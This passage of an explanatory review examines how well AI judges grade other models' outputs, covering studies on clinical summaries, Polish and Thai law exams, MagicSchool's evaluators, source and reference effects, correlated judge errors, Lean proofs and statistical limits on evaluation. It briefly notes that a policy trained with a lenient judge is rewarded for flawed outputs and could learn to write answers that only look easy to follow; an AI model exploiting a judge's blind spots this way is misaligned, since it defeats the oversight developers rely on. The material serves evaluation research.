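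The review compares agreement rates, kappas and correlations, and none of these separates missed errors from false alarms. Its evidence on missed errors comes from individual studies:

- Judges of clinical summaries were unreliable at noticing invented facts. In some cases their scores tracked the experts' less closely than those of BERTScore, an older program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning.
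- Judges of diagnosis codes confused long-standing conditions with newly inferred ones and mishandled past illnesses, which made the models they graded look better than they were.
- Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but only 0.24 after researchers had altered the concepts.

Li and colleagues also warn that a judge may miss errors by a model from its own family because both lack the same knowledge. They stress that missed errors matter most for safety, since an unsafe answer that the judge approves may never reach a human reviewer.

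Some judges come close to professionals. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports that OpenAI's o3-mini graded clinical summaries using a marking scheme already validated for human evaluators. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the median difference was zero. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding about invented facts, since those may occur in only a few summaries.

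In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose the better of two answers to questions in their fields. Their language-model judge agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time, while guessing would give about 50%.

### Two law examinations

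Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three models on the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on the same case, and the official examining committee marked the judgments out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o then marked them too, using criteria from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis.

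| Author of the judgment | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee's mark for legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o's mark for legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three models, but GPT-4o, acting as the judge, would have passed them all comfortably. GPT-4o also gave them similar marks, placing Bielik, a small Polish model, only five marks behind the best, although the committee thought Bielik's text was too terse to understand. The committee found that the models had cited irrelevant or non-existent provisions, but GPT-4o gave each of them 28 out of 30 for its use of the law. The committee's marks and GPT-4o's were much closer on style and language. The committee members admitted that they had found the texts convincing at first glance.

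This result casts doubt on the idea that a reference answer solves the problem. An AI judge can easily compare two numbers, but two legal arguments can differ in many acceptable ways, and the judge has to decide which differences matter. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, and three texts on one case are too few to show how much of the failure was due to the model and how much to the task.

The committee's marks are also open to question. According to Karp and colleagues, the committee faulted Claude for naming one adjudicator when the case required three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case required one. These comments contradict each other, so the committee or the researchers' account of its comments must be wrong. An error of this size wouldn't close a gap of 50 marks.

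In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges mark the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar examination. Every marker had the question, the official marking rules and a reference answer. Agreement among the examiners was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement among three leading LLM judges was 0.77.

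Most of the difference came from three answers. In each, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the provision that decides the point, and the official rules don't specify how to mark this. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Without these answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the three AI judges.

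The judges mostly agreed with the lenient examiners. On the three disputed answers, 22 of the 26 judges gave an average of at least 5 marks. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the strict examiner, giving two of the answers 0.5 and 1, but it gave the third 5.5. The three leading judges named the missing provision in every explanation, so the leniency didn't come from overlooking it. Whether the judges approved wrong answers depends on which examiner was right.

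A developer who chose the judge that best matched the examiners' average would tend to get one that applies the lenient reading, because two of the three examiners held it. A model trained with that judge would be penalized little for leaving out the decisive provision. These results are tentative because they rest on only 15 answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

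Eight of the judge models had also taken the exam, and those with lower scores seemed to agree more with the lenient examiners. Akarajaradwong and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory. It is also weak evidence about how well models judge answers to questions they can't answer themselves, because every judge was given the reference answer.

### False alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool sells AI tools that millions of teachers use, and runs AI judges to find faulty responses so it can improve the product. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 of these judges, which the company calls evaluators. Each checks for one kind of failure, such as a false claim, excessive praise or a reply that ignores a pupil's distress, and passes the responses it flags to human analysts.

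The analysts were getting far too many flags. After a supplier upgraded one judge's model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the responses hadn't become less accurate. A second judge reviewed 140,000 reported failures from six months of evaluations and confirmed only 6% of them.

The team made three changes. It chose the judge model separately for each kind of failure. It rewrote the rubrics so that many of them fail a response only for a clear or pervasive fault. And it had most judges grade each response up to five times, with a flag only if every run failed it. The team compared the old and new versions on 2,482 artificial prompts, with responses written by Claude Sonnet 4.5:

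| | Flags | Correct flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 4,002 | 24 | 0.6% |
| After the changes | 88 | 43 | 49% |

The old judges weren't unusually strict. Twenty-one judges reading 2,482 responses produce about 52,000 verdicts, so 3,978 wrong flags amount to a false alarm rate of roughly 7.6%. That is lower than many of the rates in laboratory tests. But real failures were so rare here that even this modest rate buried them. After the changes, the rate was about 0.09%. (Five further judges, which checked whether responses followed instructions, still raised too many flags, and these figures leave them out.)

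A judge that is made less likely to object usually misses more errors, so the team also built a test of 570 responses with severe failures. The new versions of the judges caught all of them. The test also led the team to reject a draft safety rubric that passed a reply ignoring a pupil's distress. However, it is weak evidence about subtle errors, because the team dropped borderline cases and kept a response only if human reviewers found the failure unambiguous and several AI judges agreed. The team also adjusted the judges until they did well on this test.

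The changes make the most difference to exactly the cases that the test leaves out. Suppose a judge catches a certain error with probability *p* each time it reads the response, and the runs are independent. With *k* runs that must all object, it flags the error with probability

$$p^k$$

All five runs catch a glaring error with *p* = 0.99 95% of the time. For a subtler error with *p* = 0.7, requiring all five runs to catch it lowers the catch rate from 70% to 17%. Repeated runs of one model aren't fully independent, so the actual loss is probably smaller, but it will still be greater for errors that the judge catches only sometimes.

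The new rubrics are also more lenient. Under the old rubric for excessive praise, a response could fail for three gushing phrases. To fail for excessive praise now, a response must have at least five, and the praise must also crowd out the teaching, so a reply with four undeserved compliments and a reasonable explanation can pass.

Rohlfs and colleagues say they didn't measure performance on moderate or borderline failures. Leaving these out makes sense for a company with few analysts and other safeguards. It would be riskier in training, because the policy would receive full reward for outputs whose faults were too mild to flag.

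### Errors that leave no record

The number of correct flags at MagicSchool rose from 24 with the old judges to 43 with the new ones, which suggests that the old judges missed at least 19 failures while raising thousands of false alarms. They could have missed more, because nobody checked the responses that neither version flagged. However, the team checked the two sets of flags by different methods, so some of the increase may not be real. MagicSchool investigates failures that users report, but a teacher who doesn't notice a false claim won't report it.

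When professionals check every answer, their mistakes distort the results. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and the professionals wrongly fail 5% of the right ones and catch 80% of the wrong ones. They then fail 45 right answers and 80 wrong ones. A perfect judge would pass the 45 right answers, so its false approval rate would appear to be 36% (45 of 125). The professionals also pass 20 wrong answers, and if a judge passes these too, each one counts as agreement. Field studies can therefore make a judge look worse than it is, or hide the errors it shares with the professionals.

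Professional marking is also slow compared with the release of new models. The Rwandan study appeared in July 2026 but tested judges from 2025. In the review by Li and colleagues, the most common judge was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Newer judges may well do better, but testing that would mean repeating the marking.

Professionals can find missed errors most directly by checking a random sample of the answers a judge has approved. If they find no errors in 3,000 approved answers, and their own checking is reliable, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 approved answers is wrong. At the Rwandan clinicians' rate of $9.17 per answer, checking 3,000 answers would cost about $27,500 for one judge on one task.

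## Experiments that change what the judge is given

Comparisons with experts show how often a judge is wrong, but they rarely show why. A judge that approves a false statement may never have seen the document that contradicts it, or it may have read the document and missed the contradiction. More material would help in the first case, but the second would need a better judge. Researchers can tell the cases apart by changing one thing the judge sees while keeping the judge and the answer the same.

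### Errors that don't show in the answer

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work at the AI evaluation company Hosho, ran many such experiments on seven public datasets in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. In one example, an AI assistant was asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. A judge that was given only this reply checked it for errors three times and found none. When the judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply, because the first passage gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly up to $500.

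The reply would have been correct if the passages hadn't mentioned a price. A judge that sees only the reply has to give the same verdict whether they did or not, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases, however capable it is. A judge's own knowledge can sometimes make up for what it isn't shown, but general knowledge of building costs wouldn't be enough to work out what these passages contained.

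The researchers gave three judges 1,100 claims that people had checked against source documents. The judges decided whether each claim was supported, first without the document and then with it. The worst judge with the document had a balanced accuracy of 77.5%, compared with 58.7% for the best judge without it. Without the document, the judges' balanced accuracies were within about two points of each other, although the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.8, costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

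Judges without a source can be too strict as well as too lenient. In this test, giving the judge the document cut its false alarm rate from 43% to 15%. Combined with the balanced accuracies, these rates imply that it caught 56 to 60% of errors without the document and 70 to 74% with it. On a set of news summaries, a judge without the article caught 93% of the false sentences but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. Its instructions listed kinds of error to look for, which may have made it flag more sentences.

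Giving the judge the source sometimes hardly helped. Balanced accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 70.0% on summaries of long documents, and from 61.4% to 63.9% on dialogues. These judges apparently couldn't use the information they were given. When the judge checked translations from English into two other languages, seeing the English original lowered its catch rate by 7 to 11 points.

### When a reference answer misleads

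Reference answers greatly helped the judges in the FBI test and in *No Free Labels*. Kumar and colleagues found that the benefit depends on whether the task has a single right answer. The table shows the balanced accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on two tasks. For the news summaries, the reference was another correct summary written by a person.

| What the judge sees besides the output | News summaries | Questions with one right answer |
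|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| Reference only | 55.2% | 91.9% |
| Source only | 76.9% | 85.2% |
| Source and reference | 61.8% | about 90% |

Adding the reference summary to the article raised the false alarm rate from 31% to 70%. The researchers suggest that the judge compared the two summaries, since this is easier than searching an article, and flagged true sentences that the reference left out. The result comes from one collection of summaries and one judge, though it was nearly the same in three runs. GPT-4o also had a reference when it marked the Polish law examination, in the form of the correct legal analysis, but it was far too lenient. A reference for an open-ended task can therefore mislead a judge into being too strict or too lenient.

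On the questions with one right answer, part of the improvement is almost automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference. But the catch rate also rose slightly, from 85.0% when the judge was given the source to 88.2% when it was given only the reference.

On the same question set, a judge given neither source nor reference unexpectedly did better when it wasn't shown the question either. It flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question, compared with 20% when it saw the answer alone. Perhaps the question led the judge to generate its own answer and mark down anything different. But the two prompts were also worded differently, so the question may not be the only cause.

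### Revising an answer on a judge's advice

In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its work after reading the judge's report. Two small open models had written 1,080 responses to prompts with 1,664 constraints, such as a required length or format. A program, not a judge, then checked which constraints the revised responses met. The researchers repeated the experiment with one of the models on general questions and arithmetic problems. The figures show the share of constraints met or answers correct:

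| Feedback before the revision | Instruction following | Questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original responses) | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Report from a judge that can't see the needed material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Report from a judge that can see it | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| True report from a checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction following, the judge without the task saw only the response, while the model revising it still had the instructions. When the models acted on this judge's reports, they fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. When they were told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken constraints, and the other 146 were side effects of other changes. In a smaller test with three rounds of revision, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%,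 then 71%, then 68%.

Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, but some might put the format rules in a system prompt (their standing instructions to a chatbot) and show the judge only the user's request. In a follow-up test of this setup, the judge's reports lowered the share of constraints met by 8 points, while a simple instruction to revise raised it by 6.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that what a judge sees matters more than which judge it is, but their arithmetic results don't fit this well. The judge could see the whole problem, which is all it needs to check a solution, yet only about a fifth of Gemini 2.5 Flash's complaints were justified. Its reports led the model to fix 23 solutions and break 29. With the same information, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the share of correct solutions by nearly 6 points. On the general questions, Haiku raised the share by 16 points and Gemini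 by about one. Missing information limits every judge, but the judges' ability made a large difference once they had the information they needed.

The researchers derived their hypotheses from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves. Of the 81 quantitative predictions they tested, only 32 met the standard set in advance, though 50 went in the expected direction. They recorded the predictions only in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet check them. The comparisons with and without the source held up much better than the theory.

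### References that contradict the judge

A judge may also disregard a reference answer it has been given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing the references for factual questions with wrong ones. For each question, one answer matched the original reference and another matched the replacement. The judges had to grade strictly by the reference they were given, which only required comparing two texts.

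When randomly chosen answers replaced the reference answers to science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would get by guessing. Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. In most of these errors, the judge rejected an answer that matched the new reference. Plausible replacements caused smaller drops, and GPT-4o still reached 77.1% on the science questions. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of the main tests, so stronger models may be largely free of the problem on short factual answers.

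Size alone didn't prevent these losses, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost at most 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. But asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss from 48.7 to 66.2 points on the science questions with random replacements.

The conflict with the judge's own knowledge seems to be the cause. Lee and colleagues also selected questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the new reference. The judge graded about equally well with that answer and with the true reference. This is also reassuring, because the judges could follow a correct reference on questions they had got wrong, as GPT-4o did in *No Free Labels*. They resisted references most on topics where they probably had firm knowledge, such as well-known people or scientific facts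 that don't change.

Ignoring a false reference can be useful, since reference sets contain errors. But a judge that does this may also reject a correct reference that is newer than its training data.

### Records with gaps

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) found in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* that judges can also trust supplied information too much. They used the numbered documents that define internet standards. New documents regularly replace old ones, and the publisher lists the replacements. A judge read an answer that cited an outdated document and had to notice that a newer one had replaced it. The judge saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but no statement that one had replaced the other.

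In some runs the judge also saw an entry from a record of replacements. With a complete record, the four judges caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations each. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements, so that the record wrongly listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 each judge caught:

| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
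|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Gemini caught almost every outdated citation from the texts alone and almost none once it saw the faulty record. It had all the information and could evidently use it, so a lack of information or ability doesn't explain these false approvals. Every judge caught far fewer outdated citations when the record said "no replacement recorded" than when it had no record, even though the statement was true. The judges again caught far fewer when Shah and colleagues deleted a different half of the replacements.

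A warning fixed most of the problem for three of the judges but brought back false alarms. The test included 48 answers citing documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of these when given only the texts, none when also given the faulty record, and 8 again when the record came with a warning. So the warning seems to have made GPT-5.5 disregard the record, even where it was right, instead of weighing it against the texts.

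The judges may also have lacked a way to report the conflict. In a follow-up run, they could answer that the record and the texts disagreed. Gemini gave that answer for 14 of the 24 citations, but the other three judges each gave it for at most three.

A developer could avoid the problem by having an ordinary program check the record and showing the judge only the texts. The program would catch the 24 replacements still in the record, and Gemini would catch 23 of the other 24. Together they would catch 47 of the 48, compared with the 25 Gemini caught when it was shown the faulty record. There would be some false alarms, since Gemini also flagged 6 of the 48 merely updated documents when it saw only the texts.

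It isn't clear why judges followed a record here but went against the references in Lee and colleagues' test. They may be more likely to stick with familiar facts than with something they have just inferred from two summaries. The studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so this is only a guess.

### Why extra votes add so little

Developers often take a majority vote of several judges instead of giving one judge more information. Suppose each of three judges is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when at least two of them are, which happens 10.4% of the time. But if all three are wrong on the same answers, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, despite using three times as many judge calls.

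Real judges are somewhere in between. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Under the formula, adding more similar judges can never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

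The panel of nine judges agreed with the majority of the human labellers on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have agreed with the majority on about 94%. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges didn't help much. People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent judges on pairs of chatbot answers, where it was right 93% of the time.

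Choosing judges from different companies doesn't remove the shared errors. Kohli cites a 2025 study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on some tests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that varying the prompts doesn't remove them either. In that study, two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. The average between different models was 0.24, so using different models helps somewhat.

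A judge with a very different design can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied two similar judges, JEV and Perplexity's Decider, which write no explanations. They took each one's 84 most confident errors and had three ordinary judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, grade the same items. The median of the three verdicts matched the Decider's wrong answer in 73 of the 84 cases and JEV's in 82 of 84.

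These figures probably overstate the number of real errors. Several people had rated 72 of the Decider's 84 items, and they all agreed on only five of the 72. On a separate medical set, doctors were unanimous on 11 of JEV's 12 most confident errors. The three judges still repeated JEV's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with the 10 that Rao and Callison-Burch would expect if the errors were independent. On the same set, the judges repeated the Decider's errors in 16 of 36 verdicts, with about 9 expected.

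A rule like the minority veto that Jain and colleagues tested makes a panel stricter, but it can't catch an error that every judge misses.

### Debate, search and other tools

Another approach is debate, in which two strong models argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks the more convincing case. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges answer questions about an article that only the debaters could read, but gave mixed results when the judge had the same material as the debaters. This suggests that debate may help mainly by supplying missing information, since a debater can quote the passage that settles the question. It may help less when the judge has a whole proof but can't follow the argument.

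Search also supplies information, and Kumar and colleagues' experiments suggest that it has to find the right source but can return irrelevant documents too. When their judge was given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it caught 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full text. Hiding the right source among as many as ten irrelevant documents lowered that rate by only 2 to 5 points. But when the judge was given a wrong document, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 when it had the right document and 12.4 when it had none. A search that returns only the wrong page can therefore cause more false alarms than no search.

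In some tasks, a specialised program can replace the judge. Kumar and colleagues built one from a small model that only checks whether one statement follows from another. On answers written from retrieved passages, it caught 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But on summaries that reworded their source, it flagged 92% of the correct ones as wrong.

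### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker such as Lean is much more reliable for mathematics. It reads a proof written as computer code and tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A small program called the kernel does this by applying fixed logical rules, so the fluency of an argument doesn't affect the result. The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written several versions in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

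A checker can therefore handle proofs that no person could read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026).

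Lean checks that the statement in the code follows from the axioms, but not that it is the statement people meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but their code accidentally defines "prime" to include every positive whole number. The proof is then trivial, because any such even number is 1 plus another positive whole number. Lean would accept the proof, but the original conjecture would still be open. Lean can automatically list any extra axioms a proof assumes, but somebody has to read the definitions and compare them with the intended problem.

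Such a mismatch can matter even when every step is valid. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. It described the result as part of one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. After the Lean code was released, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence. The official problem description explicitly excludes this form unless the proof also establishes further properties. Woit's objection is about what the theorem means, which Lean can't check.

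The code may also differ from the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven, about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But Lean has then checked only the proof in the code, not the argument in the paper.

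OpenAI has published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) reports that many of the proofs, but not all, came with Lean versions. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain problems. People or AI judges have to check every step of a proof that has no Lean version, but for a formalised proof they mainly have to check that the statement and its definitions are right, which usually means reading far less.

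## What can be proved or calculated about judging beyond one's ability

The proof checker Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that it could never have found. If checking were always this much easier than solving, an AI judge could supervise a policy more capable than itself. We can calculate the effects of a given error rate and prove which remedies can't work, but we can't use mathematics to predict how good judges will become.

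### Is checking easier than solving?

Anyone can check a finished sudoku by confirming that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9. Finding the solution takes much longer. The AI researcher Jason Wei collects examples like this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, including a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write, though a layperson can quickly see whether it works. People can also make checking easier by preparing an answer key or thorough tests in advance.

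Wei derives a "verifier's law" from this, which is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely matches quality, and the check can rank solutions. An AI judge is fast, can run many times in parallel and can give graded marks. But on hard tasks its verdicts often don't match quality closely, so the law doesn't justify relying on it there. Even in the Instagram example, a layperson can check only what a visitor can see, such as whether the photos load, and not whether strangers can read private messages.

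Computer scientists have a formal version of the idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. The class NP contains, roughly, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most experts believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it. But NP leaves out problems whose solutions are hard to check, so it isn't evidence that checking is easy in general. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

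The best reply is that a judge doesn't have to handle every possible program. It can reject any answer it can't follow, which rewards the policy for writing clearer ones. It can also ask another model to point out errors, since confirming a specific error is usually easier than finding it. These are good reasons for optimism, but they assume the judge notices when it hasn't understood something. A policy could also learn to write answers that only look easy to follow.

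Wei himself gives examples where checking an answer is no easier than producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. A judge reading the proposal can assess whether it sounds plausible, but can't settle whether the diet works without a study.

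*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating all such tasks as one group. One reader expects AI to automate tasks much sooner if they are merely expensive to verify. In the diet example, at least, someone could pay for the study and give the judge its results.

### Correcting an average score

Developers who know a judge's two error rates can correct the overall score it gives a model, using the method from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Statisticians call its formula the Rogan–Gladen correction:

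$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here *p̂* is the share of answers the judge passes, *q₁* is the share of right answers it passes, and *q₀* is its catch rate. The example judge that graded 1,000 answers at the start had *q₁* = 0.96 and *q₀* = 0.25, and it passed 93.9% of the answers. The formula gives (0.939 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.25 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.189 / 0.21 = 0.90, which is the true share of right answers.

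This corrects the overall score but not the individual verdicts, because each of the 939 approved answers still has a 92% chance of being right.

The correction also depends on error rates that must be measured. If the catch rate were 20% instead of 25%, the same pass rate would imply a true score of 87%. Suppose experts label 1,000 random answers to measure both rates. Only about 100 of these are wrong, so the estimated catch rate has a standard error of about four percentage points. The correction divides by 0.21, which magnifies the errors in both rates and gives the corrected score a standard error of about 3.5 points. The experts could instead estimate the true score by counting the right answers among those 1,000, with a standard error of about one point.

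Better judges reduce this problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. No judge was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat human labels alone at the same labelling budget, though the stronger judges came closer.

The formula still works if the new answers contain a different mix of right and wrong ones, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Those rates often change, as the solar-cell test showed. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose a method that keeps the estimated error rates within plausible limits. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that estimates the rates separately for different levels of the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%.

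### How many expert labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no such correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. They assume that the evaluated model is right at least as often as the judge's verdicts are, that those verdicts are right at least half the time, and that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average.

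The number of expert labels a judge can save depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the truth. The verdicts account for a share ρ² of the variation in correctness, and the experts have to settle the rest. The judge can therefore reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²).

It remains to show that ρ² is at most one half. Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, so the judge makes at least 100 mistakes. If it catches 25 of the wrong answers, it approves the other 75, which accounts for 75 of its mistakes. The remaining 25 or more must be right answers that it rejected. So at least half of its rejections are mistaken, and the same reasoning holds for any number of caught errors. Now ρ² is the product of two differences:

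$$\rho^2 = \big[P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{rejected}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{approved})\big] \times \big[\text{catch rate} - \text{false alarm rate}\big]$$

For a judge that does better than chance, the first bracket is at most one half, because at most half of the rejected answers are wrong. The second bracket is at most one, so the product is at most one half, and each label is worth at most two.

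The actual saving can be much smaller. The example judge makes 111 mistakes, and its ρ² is about 0.07, so even unlimited verdicts would reduce the number of labels needed by only about 7%. Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible saving on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. The saving was below 50% except when the leading models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B.

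Without expert labels, a weaker judge can rank models in reverse. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by whether they agree with it. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Each extra right answer differs from the judge's and is marked wrong, so A scores 95 and B scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. This is an extreme case, but Dorner and colleagues found that answers from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on MMLU, badly scrambled the ranking of the ten best models.

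The main objection to the theorem is that it assumes judging is about as hard as answering. If a judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. On a task like sudoku, where a judge can check answers with almost no mistakes, the theorem hardly constrains anything. The theorem also concerns the cost of measuring a model and doesn't directly apply to training one.

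### Hard tasks and repeated attempts

The theorem doesn't cover a policy that is usually wrong, because its assumptions imply that the model is right at least half the time. For such a policy a direct calculation is enough. Suppose a judge passes 96% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and grades 1,000 answers:

| Answers that are right | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
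|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 864 | 30 | 3.4% |
| 50% | 480 | 150 | 24% |
| 5% | 48 | 285 | 86% |

The judge is equally good in all three rows. Its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.96/0.30, or 3.2. In the last row, those odds start at 1 to 19, so most approved answers are still wrong. For 90% of them to be right, the false approval rate would have to fall from 30% to about 0.6%. On the solar-cell questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate that low only when it was given the reference answer.

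The calculation assumes that the judge has the same error rates on hard and easy tasks. Its error rates could be lower on hard tasks if the policy's failures there are obvious, such as an unfinished proof. But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a judge without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% as the model it judged became stronger. The judge also rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

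A developer might let the policy try again until the judge approves an answer. In the 5% row, this takes three attempts on average, and the approved answer is right 14% of the time. That is better than 5%, but allowing more attempts can't raise it further. If the attempts are independent, an answer approved on the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to be right than one approved on the first.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this argument and tests it on programming problems. Models wrote many programs for each problem. A program was accepted if it passed the ordinary tests, and counted as correct if it passed a much larger set. The weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Some of these models couldn't have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

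Extra attempts can also do harm when some problems are harder than others. Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time on half of the problems and 5% of the time on the other half. With the judge from the table, 26% of the answers approved on the first attempt are wrong. By the fifth attempt, nearly all the easy problems already have an approved answer, and 85% of the newly approved answers are wrong. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, it was best to stop after five attempts or fewer. If wrong answers do enough harm, it is best to make no attempts.

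Making the judge stricter can raise the ceiling. Many judges return a score, and the developer chooses the score an answer needs to pass. Suppose a stricter cut-off passes only 50% of right answers but just 2% of wrong ones. Approval then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 25, and 57% of the approved answers in the 5% case are right. The policy needs about 23 attempts per approval instead of three, but the extra computing does make the approved answers more accurate.

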